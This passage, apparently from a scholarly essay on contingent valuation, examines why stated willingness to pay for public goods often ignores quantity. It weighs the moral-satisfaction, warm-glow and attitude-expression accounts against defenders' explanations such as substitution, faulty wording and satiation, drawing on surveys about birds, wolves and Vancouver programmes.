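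Harrison is right that the hypothesis cannot be tested if satisfaction may rise or stay level as needed. It becomes testable if it holds that satisfaction stays the same whatever the quantity. People should then not offer more for a larger good, and the answers about 57 wilderness areas count against this version. The hypothesis also becomes testable if researchers measure satisfaction separately, as Kahneman and Knetsch did in their second study, because a cause with low ratings and high payments would count against it. Harrison's charge therefore does not apply to everything they did. But the strict version conflicts with some surveys, and the flexible version does not predict the flat answers that they wanted to explain.

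### Averages and individuals

The premise with the most direct evidence is that people offer more for causes that give them more satisfaction. But the evidence concerns averages for each cause, while the claim is about what motivates individuals. Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, argues that Kahneman and Knetsch's second study supported a link between satisfaction ratings and payments across causes, which they wrongly took as support for the hypothesis that respondents are paying for satisfaction. She calls this a cross-level inference, because a correlation between averages need not hold for individuals.

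For example, suppose the public consists of two people, Ann and Ben. Ann rates the satisfaction of contributing at 4 for famine relief and 2 for a museum, but would pay nothing for either. Ben gets no satisfaction from contributing, but would pay $60 for famine relief and $20 for the museum because he wants the results. The average satisfaction ratings are 2 and 1, and the average payments are $30 and $10. Both averages rank famine relief above the museum, even though the only person who would pay gets no satisfaction from contributing.

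Kahneman and Ritov had already given a reason for comparing causes instead of individuals. Contingent valuation is meant to show which public goods the population values more, so they wanted to know whether different questions produce the same ranking of goods. This justifies the method for that purpose, but it does not answer Nickerson, because we can infer little about why any one person pays from a ranking that holds for the whole population.

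A correlation among individuals would not show that people pay for moral satisfaction either. People probably expect more satisfaction from helping with problems they consider serious, and they may also pay more to solve those problems. Satisfaction could then rise with payment without being the reason for it, just as people expect more satisfaction from buying a house than a bicycle. The importance ratings make this plausible. The San Francisco visitors ranked the problems similarly whether they were rating importance or satisfaction. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a study of 16 threats to health and the environment, average WTP was also highly correlated with ratings of importance. The second study by Kahneman and Knetsch is therefore compatible with the moral satisfaction explanation but gives little reason to prefer it to the explanation that people care about the problems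 themselves.

### What the money buys

Economists may still want to count a payment even if the person is paying for satisfaction. Carson gives the standard position that motives matter little as long as a person would actually pay for the good rather than go without it. Someone who would give up $80 to feel that she had helped the birds values that feeling at $80. Kahneman and Knetsch could accept this and still maintain that the $80 is a poor measure of the birds' value. If she would get the same feeling from saving 2,000 birds or 200,000, a government cannot use her answer to decide how much more to spend on the larger programme.

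Kahneman and Knetsch's argument is weaker for taxes than for donations. They wrote of satisfaction from "a voluntary contribution", and their argument depends on each gift being too small to matter. If a tax referendum passes, every household pays, and together the payments can fund the whole programme, so a respondent who votes yes is supporting more than one small contribution.

*Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, a test of whether people treat such payments as contributions, supports this distinction. It applied the Schwartz norm-activation model, a psychological model of altruism, to six measures of willingness to pay for environmental quality. The model explained the answers except when the payments were taxes. This is only indirect evidence, because a person can act on a moral norm without enjoying it. But it suggests that moral motives matter less when the payment is a tax, as it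 is in most modern surveys. It also makes Kahneman's Ontario survey harder to explain, since that survey asked about taxes and its answers still rose only modestly.

Diamond and Hausman extended the argument in a way that avoids this problem. In a 1993 volume of Exxon-sponsored research, they pointed out that contributions in a survey are hypothetical, so a person can get a warm glow from "an unlimited number of large answers" without paying anything. Bishop calls this the good-feelings hypothesis and separates it from Andreoni's warm glow, which comes from actually giving. The good-feelings hypothesis can apply to a tax or higher petrol prices as well as to a donation, since the respondent only has to express support.

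If people were buying satisfaction, they could be reporting accurately what they would give, even while ignoring quantity. If they get the satisfaction without paying, their answers may also be far too high, which is a more serious fault in the surveys. Someone could offer $80 for birds in one survey, $80 for lakes in the next and $80 for forests in a third, until the total was more than she could pay.

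But the hypothesis has trouble explaining why people don't offer much more. If naming a generous amount costs nothing, offering $1,000 should feel at least as good as offering $25, yet the median was $25 in all three groups of the bird survey. Respondents may want to sound believable, or they may name what they would usually give to a good cause. Either way, they limit themselves to an amount that seems reasonable, and the hypothesis does not explain that limit.

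## The view that people express an attitude and buy nothing

A person who offers $25 for the birds may simply be expressing support for helping them, in dollars because the survey asks for dollars. If so, she isn't buying anything, not even a good feeling. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that answers to contingent valuation surveys are generally expressions of attitude like this one. They take the term "attitude" from social psychology, where it means a tendency to evaluate something with some degree of favour or disfavour, and they treat an emotional reaction as its core.

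This reading explains why people who could name any amount without having to pay it stop at $25. Someone who is mildly concerned about ducks would overstate her concern if she said $1,000. It does not explain why she says $25 rather than $10 or $100, and Kahneman and colleagues think the choice may be largely arbitrary. They compare it to experiments in which listeners rate the loudness of tones with whatever numbers they like. Listeners agree fairly well on how much louder one tone is than another, but some use high numbers throughout and others low ones, because nobody has given them a reference tone. Surveys that ask for dollar amounts also give respondents no reference point.

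Respondents seem to look for a reference amount. In one experiment, museum visitors considered a suggested payment for saving 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills and then named the most they would pay. The average was about $20 when the suggestion was $5 and $143 when it was $400. Suggested heights had a similar effect on guesses about the tallest redwood in California, so the shift probably comes from how people choose numbers they are unsure of, on any subject.

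Kahneman at first combined attitudes with moral satisfaction. In 1994, Kahneman and Ritov wrote that a person with a favourable attitude to a cause gets utility from contributing to it, so her contribution both expresses the attitude and buys satisfaction. By 1999, Kahneman treated expected satisfaction as one of several symptoms of the attitude, alongside the payment itself. If people buy satisfaction, the feeling is their reason for paying, whereas people expressing an attitude would name the same amount even if contributing gave them no pleasure.

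### The headline study

Much of the evidence comes from Kahneman and Ritov's museum study, described earlier, in which 786 visitors said how much they would pay and the other visitors gave ratings. Each of the four questions produced a ranking of the 37 problems, and the table gives the correlations between these rankings.

| | Payment | Support | Importance | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
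| Payment | 0.87 | | | |
| Support | 0.84 | 0.85 | | |
| Importance | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 | |
| Satisfaction | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The figures on the diagonal show how closely each ranking matched itself when the researchers redrew samples from the same answers. The ranking by payments matched the ranking by support for government action almost as closely as it matched itself. Visitors who rated importance saw only the headline, not the remedy, yet their ranking resembled the ranking by payments. People apparently responded mostly to the problem and much less to what the money would do about it.

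These are averages across people, so Nickerson's objection applies here too. Kahneman and colleagues answer it with a study by Payne and others, in which 190 citizens completed five full-length surveys, on topics such as wolves, salmon and air quality in the Grand Canyon, and rated the same goods two weeks before or after. For a typical individual, payments and ratings correlated at about 0.5. This is good evidence that individuals offer more for goods they rate highly. It gives little support to the moral satisfaction account, because the ratings concerned importance, seriousness and the value of the good, not the pleasure of contributing.

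Attitudes also need not follow the rule that more is better. Kahneman and Ritov tested this with headlines that differed by a word or two. A threat to several species of reptiles on the Mexican coast drew an average of $3.48, compared with $4.97 when the headline named sea turtles instead and $2.27 when it named lizards. Research on a bone-marrow cancer that was becoming more common drew $12.80, compared with $17.35 when the increase was among young people and $8.55 when it was among the elderly. Kahneman and Ritov had predicted that the more appealing subset would draw the most money, and the difference was statistically significant.

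They treat this as a case of people paying more for a part than for the whole, but the headlines don't quite establish that. "Several species of reptiles" need not include any turtles, and an increase in cancer among the young is different news from a general increase. A respondent with ordinary preferences could reasonably pay more for the narrower problem in either pair. The oil-spill survey described earlier is a clearer case, because people offered less for protection from all spills than for protection from small ones alone. An attitude could produce that reversal, although nobody had predicted that small spills would arouse more concern.

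The amount of good that the money would do had less effect. Visitors who read that California had 20 leaking toxic waste dumps offered $20 when asked about cleaning up all 20 and $21 when asked about four. Offers to protect old-growth groves for the spotted owl also showed no detectable difference as the share of remaining groves protected ranged from a tenth to all. Offers for AIDS prevention were higher for three African countries ($16.92) than for Zaire alone ($6.55), but offers to save the rain forest were slightly lower for two countries than for one. About 110 people answered each version, so the study could easily miss moderate differences and does not show that payments never respond to what a remedy achieves. It does show that they respond weakly and erratically.

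### One oil-soaked bird

Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people ignore quantity because they judge a large set by imagining a typical member. A respondent who reads about waste-oil ponds probably pictures an exhausted bird, its feathers black with oil, unable to escape. Her reaction to that picture determines how much she offers to pay. She pictures the same bird whether the ponds kill 2,000 or 200,000, so she offers about the same amount.

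People neglect the size of a set in other tasks as well. After a painful medical procedure, for instance, patients judge the whole experience largely by how bad a typical moment was and give little weight to how long it lasted. They don't get moral satisfaction from rating the procedure, so if the same habit of mind produces flat payments for birds, moral satisfaction is not needed to explain the payments. The resemblance is suggestive, but the bird survey did not record what respondents pictured.

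Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich tested a similar idea in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004). They distinguish valuation by feeling, in which people go by their emotional reaction, from valuation by calculation, in which they take the amount into account. They asked people what they would donate to save either one panda or four, showing some people a dot for each panda and others an appealing picture. People who saw dots offered more for four pandas than for one, while people who saw pictures offered about the same for both. Both groups were considering the same act of giving, so a fixed pleasure in giving cannot explain why only those who saw pictures ignored the number.

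A typical image explains the Vancouver survey less well, because it is hard to picture a typical member of "disaster preparedness". Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that mixed goods are different and suggest that people may value a list at little more than its most attractive item. This may be right, but it explains the Vancouver results by a different mechanism from the bird results.

Payments can still rise with quantity under this view. When a number is prominent and easy to recognise as large or small, people treat it as one more feature of the problem and adjust their answer. In unpublished research, Kahneman and Ritov told people that a species in a coastal preserve had declined by a certain percentage and asked how much of a $40 environmental contribution they would divert to restoring it. A steeper decline added about the same amount for each species, whether popular or unpopular.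 If people valued the animals restored, it should have added more for a popular species such as dolphins than for one they hardly cared about.

This allowance makes the theory compatible with the higher payments for 57 wilderness areas than for one. It also leaves the theory open to a version of Harrison's complaint, since both flat and rising payments now fit. The prediction of equal increases across species is more specific and could have failed. However, the $40 limit may have discouraged people from adding much more for the species they liked best, and each person saw several species and rates of decline, unlike respondents in the bird survey.

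Schkade and Payne repeated the bird survey and recorded respondents thinking aloud as they answered. Many talked about paying a fair share of the cost, some wanted to show concern for the environment in general, and some said they had more or less made up a number. The attitude account fits the people who used the birds to express a broader concern. Neither that account nor moral satisfaction fits those who thought about their share of the cost, and their responses support the suspicion that some people in the bird survey were estimating the price of wire netting.

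### Eleven experiments on quantity

*Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) is the most direct attempt to test warm glow against its rivals. Its 11 experiments were generally inconsistent with three explanations: that people treat the question as a request for a contribution, that they get a warm glow from taking part, and that they have a limited mental budget for certain goods. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes several of the experiments.

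One experiment addressed the idea that people see their money as a small contribution to a much larger cause. A donor who expects her $20 to add $20 worth of help to any cause has no reason to care how large the cause is. Baron and Greene therefore told respondents that the size of the good was fixed, and that the government would provide it only if more than half of them were willing to pay at least their fair share of the cost. Respondents who believed this were deciding whether the whole good was worth the money. Quantity affected respondents' answers no more than before. This result counts against the argument from famine relief, but a person could still enjoy supporting a good cause under these rules.

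In the experiment that bears most on warm glow, respondents stated the most they would pay each year for each death that a car safety device prevented per million drivers. In some questions the device prevented one death per million, and in others it prevented 10. If $50 a year is enough to give a driver a warm glow whichever device she pays for, she should offer $50 per death for the first device and only $5 per death for the second. But the amount respondents offered per death did not depend on the number of deaths prevented.

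Baron concludes that respondents were attaching a number to the type of good, road safety, without considering how much of it they would get or how much they would pay in total. The result counts against the view that they were buying warm glow and keeping track of the total payment. But a respondent who overlooked the words "for each death" would have said $50 in both cases, whatever her motive. A safety device is also poorly suited to testing for warm glow, because it protects the driver who buys it and gives her little reason to feel generous. The same question about birds would have been more informative. The safety experiments do show that people neglect quantity even when moral satisfaction is an unlikely motive.

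Baron and Greene also asked people how much compensation they would accept for losing a good. People with a small mental budget for road safety have no reason to limit what they receive, so their answers should have risen fully with the size of the loss, but they rose too little. Baron uses this result against mental budgets, but it is also hard for warm glow to explain, because people who accept money are not giving anything.

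A further argument relies on ratings. If people ignore quantity because they enjoy contributing, they should take it into account when they only have to say how important a problem is or whether the government should act. Baron cites Kahneman and Ritov's finding that such ratings were also insensitive to quantity. For example, average support for cleaning up the waste dumps, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.89 for all 20 and 2.77 for four. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people may rate each clean-up against others of its size, just as they use "large" differently for a mouse and an elephant. Payments in dollars are supposed to have a fixed meaning, so this explanation does not apply to them.

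Baron and Greene prefer the explanation that people respond to the prominence of a type of good, which Baron calls its importance. Most people readily say that life is more important than money, although the comparison means little until someone specifies how much life and how much money. In an older experiment, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to express the seriousness of various causes of death as a ratio to a standard sum, which was $10,000 for some and $1,000,000 for others. Both groups gave about the same ratios, so the implied value of preventing a death differed by a factor of 100.

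Importance in this sense is close to an attitude, but the two camps disagree about whether surveys can overcome weak responses to quantity. Kahneman and colleagues consider such responses inevitable and expect little from better instructions. Baron expects people to take quantity into account if the task makes it hard to ignore. The size of a cut in a government programme had more effect on what respondents would pay to prevent it when they chose the size themselves from a given range. Reminders of other goods helped a little in one experiment on medical insurance. Respondents valued cover for transplants and cancer treatment at $155 when asked about both together, while their separate answers added up to $180. After they had considered the full range of insurance, the figures were $163 and $165.

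### Satisfaction and importance

Experiments on road safety can show that people neglect quantity even without a warm glow, but they cannot show why people offer $80 for birds. Comparing different good causes does not settle that question either, because the causes people rate as more satisfying to support are largely the ones they rate as more important. In Kahneman and Ritov's study, payments correlated somewhat more strongly with satisfaction than with importance, which might seem to favour the view that people are buying satisfaction.

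Visitors rated the threat to reptiles about as important as skin cancer among farm workers, but they expected less satisfaction from contributing to help the reptiles and offered $3.60, compared with $12.18 for the farm workers. Payment followed satisfaction rather than importance. However, the proposed remedy was hormonal treatment for wild reptiles, and the people who rated satisfaction or made offers had read about it, while those who rated importance had not. A remedy that sounds futile would reduce both satisfaction and payments, even if people were trying to buy the outcome.

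The two ratings also change together when the context changes. Kahneman and colleagues asked 100 people about damage to coral reefs and a rise in bone-marrow cancer among the elderly, varying which came first. On scales from 0 to 6, people who considered the cancer first rated it 3.24 for importance and 2.84 for satisfaction. People who had already considered the reefs rated it 4.26 for importance and 4.18 for satisfaction, presumably because the comparison reminded them that human health matters more to them than coral.

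In a second sample, in Austin, residents who had seen only one of the problems expected more satisfaction from helping the reefs (3.47 against 2.98) but offered more money to fight the cancer ($69 against $45). The importance ratings in the first sample had also favoured the reefs. The payments therefore did not follow either rating, which is a problem for the attitude account as well as for moral satisfaction. The significance tests concerned the effect of order and not the gap in payments, so that gap may be due to chance.

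A better test would change how much satisfaction a person still wants without changing her opinion of the problem. Someone who has just paid for several good causes may want less moral satisfaction and so offer less for the next one, but she has no reason to think the next problem less important. Kahneman and Ritov's questionnaires allow a rough version of this test, because each person stated payments for 9 to 11 causes. People offered as much for later causes as for earlier ones, and the average correlation between position and payment was −0.001. This favours the attitude account, although the instructions told people to consider each cause separately. Kahneman and colleagues cite other surveys in which payments fell steadily from one cause to the next, which could happen either because people were buying satisfaction or because they were running out of money.

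Researchers can also change the means of payment. If a person names a dollar amount only to express her concern, the amount should be about the same whether the money is a gift or a tax. In *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Guagnano, Dietz and Stern found that their altruism model failed only for taxes. They suggest that selfish and altruistic considerations can both affect the answers, and that the form of payment may change the balance between them. If so, at least some respondents treat the amount as money they would actually pay, and the attitude account is incomplete.

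Nunes and Schokkaert, in *Warm Glow and Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, tried to measure how strongly warm glow affected each respondent, using answers to a list of attitude questions. They then subtracted its estimated effect from each person's offer. The adjusted payments passed the scope test, which the original payments had failed. They also passed an adding-up test, which requires the value of two goods together to equal the value of the first plus the value of the second to someone who already has the first. Nunes and Schokkaert conclude that the adjusted amounts could reflect true economic preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people have only attitudes to express.

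If warm glow adds about the same amount to the average offer for a small good and a large one, subtracting it leaves the gap between them unchanged. The adjusted payments could then pass the scope test mainly because they vary less from person to person, which makes an existing gap easier to detect. The adding-up result is stronger evidence, because someone who buys two goods separately pays for the same glow twice, and subtracting it removes the excess. But Nunes and Schokkaert identified warm glow through attitude questions, and people's general concern for good causes, expressed in dollars each time they are surveyed, would produce the same excess.

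## The view that surveys can measure real preferences

Nunes and Schokkaert thought that real economic preferences might remain once they had subtracted warm glow from people's answers. The leading defenders of contingent valuation, including Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell, Michael Hanemann and V. Kerry Smith, think a good survey can measure those preferences without that correction. They accept that some surveys get answers that ignore scale, but think this happens because the researcher has either misjudged what people want or asked a question that respondents understood differently than intended. In *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994), Hanemann answers the charge that survey results conflict with economic theory and describes improvements in sampling, questionnaires and analysis that make surveys more reliable.

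### Why motives do not matter

Carson (2012) presents a survey as a substitute for a referendum on a single public good, since Americans never vote nationally on such questions. Officials count a ballot without asking why the voter cast it, and defenders of surveys treat a stated payment in much the same way. Economists generally let people judge what is good for them, a principle called consumer sovereignty. By that standard, a real payment of $25 to protect ducks counts in full, whether the person loves ducks or wants to think of herself as generous.

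On this view, what Kahneman and Knetsch call "moral satisfaction" is a motive for paying, and its presence is no objection to the figures. Carson complains that they never listed which motives they would accept as economic. He also finds Kahneman's earlier position odd, because it treated people as ordinary consumers when they valued a lake they fished in and as ideologues when they valued one they would never visit. He compares this to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, with nothing connecting the two characters.

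Carson says the argument holds only if people would really pay the money and clearly understand what they would be paying for. He adds that answers that ignore quantity suggest that one of these conditions was not met. This concession means that defenders cannot justify a survey with such answers by arguing that motives are irrelevant. They have to explain the answers in some other way.

Some evidence supports the first condition. A 2005 handbook chapter by Carson and Hanemann reports 616 comparisons of survey estimates with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to a recreation site. The survey estimates averaged 0.89 of the behavioural ones, and the correlation between the two was 0.78. Surveys taken shortly before votes on water quality in California, a road in Colorado and open space in Oregon also came close to the actual results, although analysts usually had to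 count most undecided respondents as opponents. But the behavioural comparisons cover only goods that people use, because passive use leaves no behaviour to compare. Carson and Hanemann also found signs that journals were more likely to publish studies in which the two estimates nearly matched or differed enormously.

### Substitutes and limited income

The value of almost anything depends on what else is available. As Carson and Hanemann point out, a rise in the price of chicken hurts a household more if beef, pork and fish also become more expensive. Public goods can also replace each other, like the ponds in the earlier example.

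Suppose a town is considering several equally good programmes, and n of them together are worth 100 × √n dollars to a typical resident. The value of the last programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

| Number of programmes | Value of all of them | Value of the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 2 | $141 | $41 |
| 5 | $224 | $24 |
| 10 | $316 | $16 |

The resident's preferences are perfectly consistent, yet she values a programme at $100 on its own and at only about $16 as the last of ten. This is regular embedding, and the size of the drop is no evidence that she is buying moral satisfaction or making up numbers.

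Limited income also reduces how much payments rise with scale, but critics reply that this should hardly matter because people offer such a small part of their income. Carson and Hanemann answer that households have already committed much of their income, so they have far less to spend freely, especially if they must pay within a short time.

Kahneman and Knetsch called the value of a public good arbitrary because researchers could change it by changing the order of the questions. Carson and Hanemann reply that economic values always depend on context, and that the same problem occurs in politics, where whoever sets the agenda can influence which proposals pass. They add that governments usually ask analysts whether a single proposed programme would be an improvement, which settles the context. However, a government that valued each of the ten programmes alone would arrive at a total of $1,000,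 although residents would pay only $316 for all ten together. The order of valuation therefore matters a good deal in practice, even when everyone answers rationally.

In the same example, substitution could not explain perfect embedding, where separate groups offer the same amount, say $100, for one programme and for all ten. The tenth programme is worth much less than the first, but the ten together are still worth more than three times as much as one.

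The Vancouver survey showed both patterns. The average offer for rescue equipment fell from $123 on its own to $14 within the package, and a square-root curve would produce that drop if the package contained about 20 equally valuable programmes. On the same curve, the whole package would be worth roughly $540, but people offered $136. A different curve could fit both results only if one programme met nearly all of a person's demand for the rest. That might be true of ponds in the same small town, but rescue equipment cannot replace clean water or wilderness. Supporting one good cause may well replace supporting another as a source of satisfaction, so economists who assume that such different goods are close substitutes come close to Kahneman and Knetsch's explanation.

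### Faulty questions

The defenders mostly attribute flat answers to how researchers ask the question. Carson gives the example of a Roper opinion poll in which 22 percent of respondents appeared to believe that the Holocaust had never happened. The question contained a confusing double negative, and when Roper reworded it, the figure fell to 1 percent. Carson argues that people try to answer whatever question they think they heard, and often don't ask for clarification when they are confused.

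In a 1989 book on the method, Mitchell and Carson described several ways in which a vague description could make a survey appear to fail a scope test. Respondents may confuse a part with the whole. If a questionnaire asks about the 10 northern ponds in a county but barely explains the boundary, people may assume the programme covers all 80 and offer the same amount as the group asked about 80. A vaguely described good can also become a symbol of something larger, as when someone offers money for ducks but is thinking of wildlife in general. Kahneman would recognise this last case as an attitude to wildlife. The two sides disagree over whether a clearer description would make the person think about the ducks.

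People may also doubt that a large programme would work. Suppose a resident values clean water in 10 ponds at $20 and in 80 ponds at $40, but is sure the county will clean the 10 and gives it only an even chance of cleaning all 80. If she adjusts for the risk, she will offer $20 for either. Carson cites a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them, probably because they found complete preservation implausible. Carson and Hanemann note that researchers often cause this problem by wording the two versions as similarly as possible, even though the larger programme needs more explanation to seem equally believable.

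Carson raises a related objection to the oil-spill surveys, which described the larger plan as less likely to succeed. But the larger plan still fully protected against small spills. Its lower success rate could explain a smaller increase in what people offered to pay, but not a decrease, unless people judged the plan by its average success rate.

Sometimes the researcher describes two goods that cannot be separated in reality, a situation economists call joint production. Suppose one group reads that the government will buy a habitat to protect the five endangered species living there, and another reads that the purchase will protect only two of them. Members of the second group may reason that the habitat will shelter all five whatever the survey says. Both groups are paying for the same thing, so equal answers are correct.

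Ordinary survey research gives the defenders some support, because small changes in wording can have large effects, which suggests that respondents pay attention to the words. In one old experiment that Carson cites, 82 percent of people agreed that something "should" be done to make medical bills easier to pay, but only 63 percent agreed that something "might" be done. Putting a dollar value on a number of birds is harder, however, and someone who notices the difference between "should" and "might" may still have no idea how much more 200,000 birds are worth than 2,000.

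Better evidence comes from researchers who changed a survey and got a different result. Carson describes a pilot study on information about toxic chemicals in fish, in which people offered no more for a complete programme than for a partial one until the researcher made the questionnaire easier to understand. Something similar happened in an early study of air pollution. Hanemann and Felipe Vasquez repeated the bird survey with programmes that affected 1 percent and 10 percent of the population, and Carson and Hanemann report that people offered significantly more for the larger one. This supports the suspicion that the original percentages were too similar, but it does not show that people would respond to the number of birds if the percentages stayed the same.

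The way a survey is conducted may affect the answers even when the questionnaire stays the same. In Schkade and Payne's think-aloud version of the bird survey, 87 people answered at a slower pace, with an interviewer in the room. Carson lists the median offers for the three groups, from fewest birds to most, as $25, $30 and $50, whereas the median in the shopping-mall survey was $25 for every group. Schkade and Payne had found no significant difference between the groups, but Carson reanalysed their data with a test for a steady rise and obtained a one-sided p-value below 0.05. His estimate implies that the typical offer roughly doubled between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. The result is fragile because each group had only about 29 people, and a doubling is a weak response to a hundredfold increase in the number of birds.

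### When people do not want more

A scope test assumes that people want the additional quantity. They may have reached satiation, where more of the good is worth nothing to them, or they may want less of it. Carson describes a survey on raising the water level of Mono Lake in California. Respondents valued the first rise highly and the second even more, but the third hardly at all. The third rise would have toppled many of the tufa towers, the lake's famous mineral columns, and displaced some of its wildlife. Respondents noticed this even though they were judging several levels at once, which might have led them simply to name a higher figure for more water.

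Heberlein and colleagues looked for such reasons in northern Wisconsin, where about 200 wolves lived and the state was preparing a plan to manage them. They surveyed property owners in two counties about four goods. People first rated the smaller and larger amounts of each good in a postal questionnaire. An interviewer then telephoned to ask for the largest one-time payment they would make to a public trust fund for one of the two amounts, chosen at random. About two weeks later, the interviewer asked about the other amount. In all, 617 people completed every stage. The table gives the average offers from the first call.

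| Good | Smaller amount | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining water quality | $107 (one chain of lakes) | $260 (all lakes in two counties) |
| Stopping spear fishing by Chippewa Indians | $47 (one chain of lakes) | $102 (all lakes in two counties) |
| Increasing the number of wolves | $42 (to 300) | $40 (to 800) |
| Protecting biodiversity | $173 (two counties) | $125 (northern Wisconsin) |

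The $2 difference for wolves was not statistically significant, so the survey failed its scope test. On a scale from 1 to 7, however, people had rated the prospect of 300 wolves at 4.49 and 800 at only 3.46. In a later interview, someone who had offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800 explained that the larger number would anger the public and cause trouble for the wolves. An economist on the team remarked that these people weren't stupid, even though they weren't showing scope.

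Bishop, one of the researchers, later described the 2005 journal version as finding that people would pay more for 300 wolves than for 800. The averages in the 2001 conference paper don't support a claim that strong. They also include many people with no interest in wolves, since 42 percent would pay nothing for either number.

The researchers concluded that passing a scope test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a survey to be valid. The answers about wolves show that it is not necessary. The interviews suggest that it is not sufficient, because one man who offered $30 for 300 wolves and $75 for 800 admitted that he knew almost nothing about the subject. The answers about biodiversity were worse, because many people took the word to mean nature in general. Heberlein and colleagues warn against using such answers to value biodiversity as scientists define it.

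Some of the interviews fit the critics' view better. One respondent offered $100 for the chain of lakes and $100 for all the lakes, and said that the sum was the most the family would ever give to another environmental programme and had nothing to do with the cost of cleaning a lake. Even for water quality, which easily passed the test on average, only 41 percent of individuals offered more for all the lakes than for the chain.

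The explanation for the wolf result does not apply to the bird survey. Eight hundred wolves might attack pets and livestock, but nobody is likely to object to saving more ducks by covering oil ponds. People are also unlikely to stop valuing additional birds after the first 2,000.

### Gaps too large to believe

Even economists who accept that substitution matters may doubt that it matters this much. Bishop names Daniel McFadden, John Payne and Ian Bateman among the researchers who have suggested that some embedding gaps are too large to be credible. He concedes that a drop like the one for disaster preparedness in Vancouver, from $152 alone to $29 within the package, may be hard to believe.

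The defenders answer that theory gives no reason to expect a small drop. A shopper can buy less beef when chicken is cheap, but a resident cannot choose how much clean air she gets. Carson cites an analysis by Nicholas Flores, which found that large order effects should be normal for goods whose quantity people cannot choose. Bishop adds that similar gaps appear for vaccinations and in experiments where people spend real money on private goods, so the problem is not confined to surveys about good causes. His point helps the surveys but weakens the argument that the answers reflect ordinary preferences. If people are inconsistent when they shop, a survey may record their preferences accurately and still give economists nothing stable to measure.

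Peter Diamond proposed the adding-up test partly to settle how large a response should be. Carson and Hanemann object with an example, but the test gives the right answer in it. A traveller would pay $50 for a shabby hotel room if it were the only one available. If she already had that room for free, she would pay $200 for a luxury room. The test implies that she would pay $250 for both, which sounds absurd because she can sleep in only one. But she would pay the same $250 for the luxury room alone, since it is worth $200 more to her than the shabby room, which is worth $50 more than nothing. Having the shabby room as well adds nothing to the total.

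Their practical objection is better. To run the test, researchers usually have to ask some respondents to pretend that they have already received and paid for one good, which people may not take seriously. Whitehead (2025) accepts the adding-up test as a check on whether the method behaves as theory predicts, but considers it a flawed measure of whether a response to scope is large enough to matter economically. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, also replied to Desvousges and other critics who had demanded an adequate response to scope. The two sides have not agreed on a figure for an adequate response.

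### Explanations after the fact

Defenders of the surveys have so many explanations for a failed scope test that one of them will fit almost any failure. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in a passage that Carson quotes, wrote that when results conflict with economic theory, either the surveys were defective or the method does not measure preferences accurately, and that one has to look at all the tests to judge which is more likely. Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, concluded more harshly that the answers are unlikely to represent economic values of any kind. Carson answered with a list of more than 30 surveys in which people offered to pay more for a larger amount of the good.

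Heberlein and colleagues defend the survey method but admit that even a few failures are troubling. They ask what would become of the theory of gravity if one rock in five landed on the ceiling, and suggest that the rising rocks may be helium balloons in disguise. The comparison helps defenders of the method only if they can identify what makes a survey an exception before they see its results.

Surveys can sometimes measure real preferences. Mitchell and Carson published their list of faults two years before the bird survey took place, so the complaint about its percentages was not invented to explain away the result. The Wisconsin researchers collected their ratings before they asked about money. The larger programme had higher ratings for water quality and spear fishing, and the average payment rose. The smaller programme had higher ratings for wolves and biodiversity, and the average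 payment did not rise. The ratings were therefore consistent with the change in average payment for all four goods, though four is a small number. They predicted individuals' payments less well, since people who rated water quality in all the lakes above water quality in the chain were not significantly more likely to offer more for all the lakes.

The redesigned surveys are also tests that could have failed. But a researcher who keeps rewriting a questionnaire until people offer more for the larger good will eventually have a survey that passes, and readers seldom hear about revisions that made no difference. The redesigned surveys would be more convincing if researchers identified the fault beforehand, corrected only that fault and reported the new answers whatever they were.

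Bishop makes the same complaint about the critics' good-feelings hypothesis, calling it a rationalisation after the event. If expressing support is free and enjoyable, he asks, why did the Vancouver respondents who began with environmental services not name a larger sum when they came to disaster preparedness? This objection is weaker than he supposes, because the interviewers had asked those people to divide a total they had already stated, so their answer for disaster preparedness could not exceed it.

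## Whether warm glow would make payments ignore quantity

Critics who use warm glow to explain why people pay the same at every scale usually cite James Andreoni, but his model of giving predicts this only for people who want nothing but the glow. Someone who also cares about the result, even a little, should pay more for a larger amount of the good.

### Andreoni's model

Andreoni wanted to explain how people give to charity. Economists had treated charity as a public good that donors pay for voluntarily. A donor who wants only the result, such as fewer hungry people, does not care who pays, so she has a strong reason to leave the giving to others. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, note that such models predict very little giving. Yet most households give something each year, and Americans give nearly 2 percent of their income on average.

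The older models also predicted that tax-funded grants to a charity would replace private gifts dollar for dollar, which economists call complete crowding out. Suppose a woman gives $100 to a food bank, and the government then taxes her $30 and passes the money to the same food bank. If she cares only about how much the food bank receives, she will cut her gift to $70, so she still gives up $100 and the food bank still receives $100 from her. Bishop notes that this prediction did not fit the data.

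Andreoni's solution was to let a person's gift affect her utility in two ways. In the notation of EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, a page from an online economics handbook, her utility is

U(x, g, Y),

where x is her private consumption, g is her own gift and Y is the total supply of the public good, which comes from her gift, other people's gifts and taxes. Whatever she gives, she cannot spend on herself, so x + g equals her income after tax. Her gift matters to her because it adds to Y, and also for its own sake. The second effect is warm glow. If the woman in the example cut her gift to $70, the food bank would lose nothing but she would lose some of her glow. She might therefore give $85, and the food bank would end up with $15 more than before the tax.

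The model does not specify why people value their own gifts. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, mentions social pressure, guilt and sympathy as well as the desire for a warm glow. Someone who gives because a neighbour is watching fits the equation as well as someone who enjoys giving, so the term covers more than Kahneman and Knetsch's "moral satisfaction".

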